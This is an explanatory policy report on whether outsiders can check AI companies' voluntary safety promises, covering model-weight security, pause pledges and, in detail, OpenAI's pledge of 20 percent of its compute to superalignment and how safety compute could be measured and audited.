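# AI company promises that outsiders cannot check: model weight security, safety resources and research restraint

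## What AI companies promise and what outsiders can check

Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Since 2023, they and several of their competitors have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard the models against theft, give staff and computing power to safety research, and refrain from some kinds of development. Most of these promises are voluntary. Anyone can check a few of them online. Others concern what happens inside a company's offices and data centres, and outsiders who see only its products and publications cannot tell whether the company keeps these promises.

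Many of the promises concern model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described them as the mathematical instructions that allow a model to function. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it and without the owner's controls on its use. Other promises concern compute, or computing power. Companies usually measure it in chip-hours, with one chip-hour being one specialised chip running for one hour. Training a new model, testing it and serving it to customers all require compute, so a chip-hour used for safety research cannot go to the next product.

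### Where the promises are

The first large set of promises dates from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls model weights "the most essential part of an AI system". Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen signatories on their public record.

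OpenAI reprinted the full text of the eight commitments in *Moving AI governance forward*. Under the third, companies limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose job requires it, run a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Under the sixth, they publish a report on each significant new model. The others cover subjects such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), watermarks and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The companies intended the commitments to stand until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor what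 the signatories did.

The UK and South Korean governments secured a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. In the text, which AGORA keeps as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies repeated the pledge to protect unreleased weights. They also agreed to define the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, a set of rules for what it will do when its models reach given levels of danger.

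Twelve companies have since published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, starting with what each document commits its company to do. The testing organisation METR had compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment. They also expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is much weaker than promising it. OpenAI now has two frameworks. It wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for specific regulatory obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework also includes what OpenAI describes as "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

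The remaining promises appear in blog posts and interviews. On the day of the Seoul summit, OpenAI posted a list of ten safety practices that it said it used. It had also pledged in a 2023 blog post to give safety research 20 percent of its computing power. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly review of AI companies, describes these statements as heavily conditional. Each would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on identical terms, and none defines what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

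The newest promises are in an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It is voluntary too, and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Specified, observable, verifiable

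Economists have studied for decades how one party can rely on another's promise when it cannot watch the other at work. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, separates three obstacles. The parties may be unable to describe the promised action fully in advance. One party may be unable to see whether the other took the action. And even if they can describe the action and see it, a court may be unable to establish what happened. A promise about AI may face any of these obstacles.

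A promise is *specified* if its wording is exact enough that two people with full access to the company would agree on whether the company had kept it. This test concerns only the wording, not whether the company keeps the evidence secret. Many of the 2023 commitments fail it. Wang and colleagues found that the text of the commitments has no "decidable criteria", so they had to divide it into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies. One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, and two people with full access could still disagree about that.

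Loose wording also lets companies meet a promise with a weak measure. They promised "bug bounties", rewards for outsiders who report faults in their systems. A year later, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies, told the newsletter Transformer that such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment" (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). Ee and O'Brien found a similar gap in the pledge to release weights "only when intended", because the White House did not explain how a company should decide what it intends (*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*).

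In July 2023, the commitments that mention particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company in second place could therefore release a model slightly less powerful than its rival's without those commitments applying. The September version instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model, which closed this loophole for the new signatories.

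Conduct is *observable* if a party outside the company can see it or reliably infer it. Economists call the opposite case hidden action. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models an employer (the "principal") who pays an agent to work but sees only the result, which depends on luck as well as effort, so the contract can reward only the result. In the paper's worked example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. Under the best contract, he puts in one unit of effort if the owner can watch him, but half a unit if the owner sees only how long the machine ran. Tying his pay more closely to the running time would expose him to too much risk, because he is risk-averse.

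Holmstrom wrote that the natural remedy is to spend money on monitoring, and he proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can leave both sides better off. Someone who wants to know how well an AI company guards its weights is in a worse position than the owner of the machine, who at least knows when it stops. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice a theft, and if it does, it may not tell anyone.

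Conduct is *verifiable* if someone can prove it to a third party, such as a court or an arbitrator. Hart and Moore (1985), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, model a contract whose parties observe facts they cannot prove in court. A buyer and a seller agree on a later sale, and before it takes place both learn what the item is worth to the buyer and what it will cost the seller. The court learns neither, and can establish only whether the sale took place, what the buyer paid, and what letters the two sent each other. A clause that tied the price directly to the buyer's valuation would be clear to both parties, but no judge could enforce it. Unless the contract makes the price depend on the letters, it can set only two prices, one for a sale and one for no sale. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, credit the distinction between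 observable and verifiable information to a 1986 article by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

The same could happen in AI if a company promised an outside testing group its finished model a week before release, then handed over an earlier, weaker version. The testers might realise this when the public model answered their questions differently, but they could not prove the breach if the only record of which version they received was on the company's servers.

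Conduct can also be verifiable without being observable, a case that Hart and Moore's model leaves out. What an AI company does out of outsiders' sight from day to day may still be provable later, because a court can order the company to produce its records and an auditor with inside access can read them.

### Four promises compared

Outsiders can check a promise to publish a safety report before each new model's release, because anyone can see whether the report exists and whether it came out before the model. If a report was missing, archived web pages would prove it. The commitment the companies made in 2023 is looser because it sets no deadline, so a company that published months late could argue that it had kept its word.

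Publishing the report also proves very little about the testing it describes. WilmerHale noted that the testing commitment names no common set of tests or benchmarks. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies claim comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders do not know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. So a company can publish a report as promised while falling short on its promise to test properly, which outsiders cannot check.

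A promise to keep weights secure is weak on all three counts. "Secure" has no meaning until someone names the attacker, because defences that stop a dishonest employee may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service. The White House text requires a company's insider-threat programme to match the protection it gives its "most valuable intellectual property", so a company that protects all its secrets poorly could protect its weights equally poorly and still comply.

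Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company protects its model weights. The Future of Life Institute writes that it cannot assess spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose it. Among the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues found distinctively poor scores for weight security. Even a publicly known theft would not prove that the company had broken its promise, since a capable enough attacker can beat a company that did everything it promised. An auditor could test the defences directly, but would still need a standard to test them against.

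The pledge to give safety a fifth of compute is vague, although its number makes it look like the most exact of the four promises. It could mean a fifth of the chips the company owns today or of everything it will buy over several years, and the company could meet it as an average or all at the end. It is also unclear what counts as safety work. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count all the compute for that work as safety. If the pledge settled these points, internal records of which team ran which job on which chips could show whether the company had kept it. Outsiders can't learn the total compute or how it was divided from the company's products or research papers.

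The last example is a promise never to use a certain training method, such as rewarding or punishing a model for the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such a promise can be well specified, because engineers can define many methods precisely, though there will be borderline cases in which the forbidden pressure reaches the model indirectly. But the promise covers every training run the company ever does, so to prove compliance the company would have to produce all its training records and show that there were no others, while a single record can prove a breach. The finished model is poor evidence either way, because different training methods can produce models that behave alike.

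| Promise | Specified? | Observable? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report before release | Yes, given a definition of "release" | Yes | Yes, from dated public pages |
| Keep model weights secure | Only with a named standard of attack or defence | No, apart from thefts that become public | In part, by an auditor who can test the defences |
| Give safety a fifth of compute | Only if the wording settles the total, the period and what counts as safety | No | Only from internal usage records |
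| Never use a certain training method | Yes, if the method has a sharp definition | No | Breach: from one training record. Compliance: only from a complete set |

### Secret breaches and open changes

A breach is conduct that breaks a promise still in force. If a company first announces that it no longer holds itself to a promise, acting against that promise is not a breach, however bad the company's reasons. Press coverage often confuses the two. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how far to rely on a company, because people can object or adjust to an open change, whereas a secret breach leaves them relying on a promise the company is no longer keeping.

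The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", and undertook to explain any change and their reasons in public updates. A company that rewrites its framework without a public explanation has broken that undertaking, even if the new rules are sensible. It is debatable whether the right to evolve extends to dropping the promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain. The clause applies to the paragraph containing that promise, but dropping a promise is hard to describe as a change in the approach to meeting it.

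In July 2026, US public radio stations carried a story from Boston's WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The study was the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence for it on nine companies and 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered the Institute's survey. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, and no company scored above a C+ overall.

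The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own initiative if their models approached stated danger limits. It also found that some had made pausing conditional on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and judged that it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

There are reasons to discount the grades somewhat. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises firms that publish their weights. Neither point weakens the finding about pauses much, because that finding concerns the content of public commitments, and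 sceptics can compare the old wording with the new.

For the same reason, "quietly" is a little misleading. Anthropic, for one, dropped its pause commitment in a published revision of its framework. The index could hardly have detected a secret breach, because the institute works mainly from public information and says it "must assume official reports are truthful". The index is good evidence that companies withdraw burdensome promises, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they break promises they haven't withdrawn.

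The withdrawals may be mildly reassuring on that second point. A company that felt free to ignore a promise nobody could check would have had little reason to face public criticism for rewriting it. Perhaps its staff took the old wording seriously, or its lawyers did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislators increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. But this is an inference from motive, and it doesn't help the people the promise was meant to protect. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to drop the pledge.

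Some promises include exceptions that let a company avoid them without withdrawing them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This comparison is often sensible, because holding back a model protects fewer people if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous one. But it could also let a company release a model that it would otherwise have to withhold under its framework, based on its own private estimate of the risk from a competitor's model. Unless the company explains its decision, outsiders who see the release cannot tell whether it used the exception or broke the promise.

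### Why some secrecy is legitimate

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private, especially about security. Thieves could use a published list of staff with access to the weights to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. If a company disclosed how large a file transfer must be to trigger an alarm, a thief would copy the weights in smaller pieces. Wang and colleagues accept that security concerns may keep companies from describing their weight protection and insider-threat programmes. They add that a company sometimes lacks the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government or another firm.

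Publishing test results can be dangerous. An exact account of how a model helped its testers plan a biological attack would help others plan one. Under the White House commitments, companies should publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that doing so is responsible.

Much of what an outsider would need to check a promise about compute or training methods is a trade secret, which has value only while competitors do not know it. If a company published a breakdown of its compute by project, rivals would learn how large its next training run is and which ideas it is prioritizing. Opening all its training records to prove that it had never used a forbidden method would also reveal every method it had used.

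The Seoul signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the ...". The exception is reasonable, but each company decides for itself when it applies. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is staying silent to protect strong defences or because it has none. The Future of Life Institute often runs into this problem, and reports that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation.

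Wang and colleagues gave the companies an average score of 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. A zero on an indicator means that their search found no sufficient public document from the company. They note that this does not establish a breach, because the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. They still marked companies down for not publishing evidence, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

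They also argue that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. That seems right for at least some of the missing information. A company can say whether it has a programme to detect malicious insiders, or name the outside security standard it follows, without revealing how to get past either.

The arguments for keeping information from the public are much weaker against sharing it with a few people who are bound to keep it confidential. The Seoul text reflects this, since its signatories agreed to share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. They also agreed to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing whether a company follows its own framework, so one that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

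## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It announced the Superalignment team to lead the work, and dissolved the team ten months later. Insiders have since told reporters that the team received only a small part of the promised compute, while OpenAI has insisted that it is keeping its promise. The usage records are private, and even they might not resolve the dispute, because some interpretations of the promise require forty times as much compute as others.

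### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI first made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), posted on 5 July. The new team would work on getting future AI systems to do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

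The post makes the compute promise twice, in slightly different words. OpenAI first introduces the team and dedicates a fifth of its secured compute "to this effort". Later it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligence, its word for AI much smarter than people. There it calls the team its main research bet and says it expects many teams to contribute. It also says the team's work is in addition to existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias.

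Leike explained the number in two interviews that summer. In Daniel Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he defined "secured to date" as all the computing power OpenAI then had access to or had ordered. OpenAI needs such a definition because it owns very little of the hardware it uses. It rents from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power.

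Leike told Filan that OpenAI chose 20 percent because the figure was large enough to show that the company was serious and small enough to leave it the compute to train frontier models. Filan asked whether the share would stay the same as OpenAI acquired more chips. Leike said it depended on how things went. He said the work might need much less than the pledged amount, or it might need more, in which case he would have to ask for more.

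Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, relayed a sceptical listener's question about whether a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would soon look small, since the company's compute was growing every year. Leike did not deny this, but he thought the pledge should be compared with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, and said the increase was a lot more than threefold. When Wiblin remarked on how much compute each member of the new team would have, Leike replied that it was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team", and that a group better at running things at scale might end up using much of it.

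Listeners who heard both interviews in full would have understood the promise as fairly modest. Most people encountered a shorter version that made it sound more generous. In his own introduction, Wiblin said OpenAI was giving the project over 20 percent of its computational resources, and he did not mention a cut-off date. The South China Morning Post described the promise as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes chips the company had not yet bought.

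### The reported shortfall

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. The company told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the group, reassigning them and redistributing their work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

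A few days later Fortune published a much fuller account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* (Kahn, 2024), based on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. According to the article, OpenAI allocated its chips through a budget that it reassessed every quarter, and the Superalignment team's allocation was far below the pledged amount. Researchers could request extra capacity between budget meetings, known inside the company as "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of chips had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

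The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The timing matters for judging OpenAI's intentions. The company could have made the promise sincerely in July and lost interest after the power struggle in November, but if the shortage began at once, it is harder to believe that anyone had set the chips aside.

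All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But one of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

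Fortune's sources gave no figure for how much compute the team received. A figure appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In a passage that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who according to the article told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

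OpenAI disputes at least part of this. Farrow and Marantz note the company's disagreement right after writing that the researchers believed it was reserving better hardware for work that made money. The passage contains no separate denial of the 1 to 2 percent estimate or of Murati's reported remark. This doesn't mean OpenAI accepts either one, and the note may have been meant to cover more than the sentence before it.

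The evidence for a shortfall is good, but there is less of it than two investigations and ten sources would suggest. The team had only about 25 members at the end, so some of the New Yorker's four sources may well have been among Fortune's six. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously. Fortune's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from critics. People who are refused chips also have reason to be resentful. However, Leike, who co-wrote the pledge, complained publicly under his own name. He described a shortage and did not mention the 20 percent, although The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* summarised his complaint as a claim that OpenAI had not kept the commitment.

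### How the wording changed

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was.

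OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote the company's reply, which Council reported in *OpenAI Reaffirms Commitment to AI Safety Following New Lawmaker Concerns*. Kwon said OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Altman made the same point on X on 1 August, in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. He presented the pledge as a restatement of what OpenAI had said the previous July.

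| Version | A fifth of what? | Over what period? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, summer 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | "A multi-year period" | AI safety across the company |
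| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon was largely right that OpenAI had not promised the compute to a single team. The opening of the announcement suggests that it had, but the later passage does not. Leike also told Wiblin within weeks that the compute was not all for one team, long before OpenAI had a scandal to explain.

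In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of current models as separate work. A year later, Kwon described the pledge as covering "safety" in general. He may have been repeating the broader term from the senators' question, but he also wrote that the pledge had always been intended to be that broad, which the 2023 announcement does not support.

The change could make the promise far easier to keep. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's existing models had outgrown his old team and become a project for more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, elsewhere in the company. OpenAI needed that work to make ChatGPT a good product. If the computing power used for that work counts towards the 20 percent, the company might reach its target without giving any more to superintelligence research.

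Kwon's version also left out the four-year limit. "A multi-year period" has no end date, so an outsider could never say that the compute was overdue. Altman's post made the promise sound bigger by leaving out the words that tied it to the compute of 2023. Someone who read only the post would reasonably expect a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI described a different promise and said this was what it had meant, without withdrawing the pledge or announcing a change to it.

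Neither statement contained the numbers needed to check it. OpenAI would have to disclose how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much it had since used for the promised purpose, and what it counted as that use. In a later update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described work with the outside testers METR and Apollo Research, rewards for finding security flaws, and research on red-teaming. These activities are real and some are easy to confirm, but listing them doesn't show what share of the company's compute they used.

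### How much is a fifth?

Part of the confusion comes from treating compute as a stock when researchers use it as a flow. A company secures or contracts for chips, which then deliver chip-hours for years. "20% of the compute we've secured" could mean a fifth of the chips for the whole four years, or a fixed quantity of chip-hours that OpenAI would hand out gradually.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 delivers 100 units of work a year, the company uses no other compute in the first year, and its total then triples annually. It would use 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, or 4,000 altogether.

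If the pledge was for a fifth of one year's output from the 2023 chips, spread over the period, it comes to 20 units in total. If it was for a fifth of those chips' output every year, it comes to 20 units a year, or 80 in total. If it was for a fifth of all the compute OpenAI used, as Altman's post suggests, it comes to 20, 60, 180 and 540 units in successive years, or 800 in total.

| What OpenAI gives | Total over four years | Share of all compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 |
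|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 20 units | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 20 units | 1% | 0.6% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips every year | 80 units | 20% | 0.7% |
| A fifth of all compute every year | 800 units | 20% | 20% |

The second row follows the last possibility Kahn's source described. The 80-unit reading seems the most natural meaning of "dedicating" a fifth of one's hardware for four years, though OpenAI never endorsed it. Even under that reading, the fifth shrinks to less than 1 percent of the company's compute by the end of the four years.

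The tripling is a realistic assumption. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. Spending has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing bill at more than $15 billion, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still put the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. Dollars and gigawatts probably understate the growth in actual computation, since newer chips do more computation per dollar and per watt.

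Slower growth would narrow the gap but not close it. If compute only doubled each year, the three totals would be 20, 80 and 300 units, and 5 units would still fall from 5 percent of the total to 0.6 percent.

The model's starting figure of 100 units excludes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which Leike explicitly counted. If those orders doubled the base, the smallest version of the pledge would rise from 20 units to 40, still only 1 percent of the four-year total.

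The New Yorker valued the pledged compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, or 0.5 percent of the $50 billion that Brockman expected OpenAI to spend in 2026. Twenty percent of that year's spending would be $10 billion.

It has never been clear whether the pledge meant 20 percent of all OpenAI's chips, including those that serve ChatGPT users. According to a report quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI rented a cluster from Microsoft equivalent to 350,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and about 290,000 of these were running ChatGPT. Twenty percent of the whole cluster would be 70,000 chips, more than the 60,000 not running ChatGPT, while 20 percent of those 60,000 would be 12,000.

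That cluster was not typical of the company. According to the press reports behind Epoch AI's estimates for 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running models for users, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research compute whose cost it spread over several years. But the example shows why an executive might consider a fifth of all compute impossible while a researcher might consider a fifth of the research budget reasonable.

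### Did OpenAI break its promise?

In the fuller sentence of its announcement, OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team, and Leike himself read it that way in 2023. Kahn's article treats the compute as owed to the team, and most of the staff probably understood the pledge that way too. On that reading, OpenAI broke its promise, because the team got 1 or 2 percent by its members' estimate and then ceased to exist with more than three years of the pledge left.

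If compute given to other teams also counts, the reported figures can't show on their own whether OpenAI kept its promise, because they cover only one team. Suppose OpenAI owed a fifth of its 2023 chips every year. In the first year it had to provide 20 units, and the team received 1 or 2, so other groups would have had to use at least 18 on superintelligence alignment. This is very hard to believe of a company that was refusing extra chips to the team it had set up for this work. A fifth of all compute also comes to 20 units in the first year, so the same reasoning applies. On either reading, OpenAI almost certainly fell short if the insiders' figures are roughly right.

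It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept the smallest version of the pledge. At an even pace, OpenAI owed 5 units in the first year, and other teams could conceivably have supplied the 3 or 4 that the Superalignment team did not get. Growth in OpenAI's total compute would have made the pledge easier to meet. If OpenAI had kept giving this research 1 percent of its total compute for all four years, it would have provided 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, or 40 in total. That is twice the amount required, from a share that sounds damning in the New Yorker.

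The announcement also did not require OpenAI to provide the compute at an even pace. If OpenAI could leave most of it until the fourth year, it would have until July 2027 to keep the promise. In the model, the full 20 units equal less than three days of the company's computing in the fourth year.

The team had a reason to leave most of the computing power until late. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then run it at a very large scale, so it might use few chips in its first year and far more in its last. Leike told Filan that he hoped to have the methods worked out after about two years and the automated researcher mostly finished after three. He told Wiblin that his field did not yet have anything it could simply run at scale.

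But low early use would then have been the team's choice, and insiders say the team asked for chips and executives refused. Yet in 2023 Leike had been confident that a good plan for using more compute would get him more, well beyond the pledged fifth if necessary. OpenAI then dissolved the group best placed to use the compute later, though it could still have given the chips to researchers elsewhere in the company.

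Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic is also hard to reconcile with the smallest reading. Five percent of a scarce resource is a real sacrifice in the first year, but a promise that OpenAI could meet with a few days of computing in 2027 is realistic. If the New Yorker's account of the conversation is accurate, at least one senior executive thought the company had promised much more.

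thezvi argues that the pledge was a sham from the beginning, and objects most of all to the sequence: OpenAI proposed the commitment itself, people acted on it, and the company then told them that it had never been feasible. People did act on it. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Whether OpenAI's leaders were insincere in July 2023 is more than the published evidence can establish, particularly as most of Kahn's sources dated the worst of the shortage to after the boardroom fight. The complaint about reliance does not depend on their sincerity, though. Researchers who stayed for the sake of a fifth of the compute had made their decision before they learned how little the words might oblige OpenAI to give them.

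In 2024, Kwon and Altman defended a version of the promise that covered safety work of every kind. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI spent a fifth of its computing power this way, and it may have comfortably exceeded that share. Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's described the budget of one small team, and could not have known how much of the company's other computing might later be counted as safety work.

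## How the share of computing power spent on safety can be measured and audited

OpenAI's pledge left too much undefined for anyone to audit. Before an auditor can check a promise to devote some share of compute to safety, the company has to define total compute, choose a unit that makes different chips comparable, set a rule for what counts as safety, and name a period. The auditor then needs a trustworthy log of what the chips were used for. In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of compute it had used for safety in a single week. Two months later, two researchers described how a company could produce such figures throughout the year and how outsiders could test them.

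### The total and the unit

Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a company uses in total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The top of that range is one and a half times the bottom, so if OpenAI published only the number of chip-hours it had used for safety, readers could not tell whether safety's share of the company's compute was 10 percent or 15 percent.

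The company knows its own total much better, but it can still choose what to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out seven principles for counting the compute used to develop a model. Because laws that apply only above a certain amount of compute give developers a reason to report less, the first principle is to count everything, including preparing data and discarded versions of the model. The paper gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training a stronger DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned.

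The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving discarded versions out of compute counts. Doing so would make the share used for safety look larger. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for everything else, including 40 for training runs it abandoned. Safety's share is 6 percent of the total, but 10 percent if the company leaves out the abandoned runs.

Some of the other principles also carry over. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate what they cannot measure, such as the compute used to generate answers they buy from another company's model, as long as they justify each estimate in an itemised report that an auditor can check. They also propose revising the standards regularly, perhaps every quarter, and setting separate limits for compute and money, because data written by people is expensive but uses no compute. A compute share also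 leaves out safety work that people do without chips.

Chips also differ in speed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests converting every chip's hours into hours of one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100, and publishing the conversion ratios. Suppose a safety team has 1,000 old chips and the rest of the company has 1,000 new ones that each do four times as much work. The team has half of the chip-hours but only a fifth of the computing power. A researcher said that most of the compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team was on the oldest cluster. If so, a raw count of chip-hours would have overstated the computing power the team received.

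### Anthropic's figure for one week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

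This figure is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips used to serve customers. Safety research would be less than 6 percent of all the compute Anthropic uses. Readers also can't compare the figure directly with the fifth that OpenAI pledged, because that was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure the company's total effort on safety, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The caveat is fair, because a team can do good safety research by studying a small model or reading transcripts. But it is also convenient for AI companies, and a shortage of chips reportedly held back OpenAI's Superalignment team.

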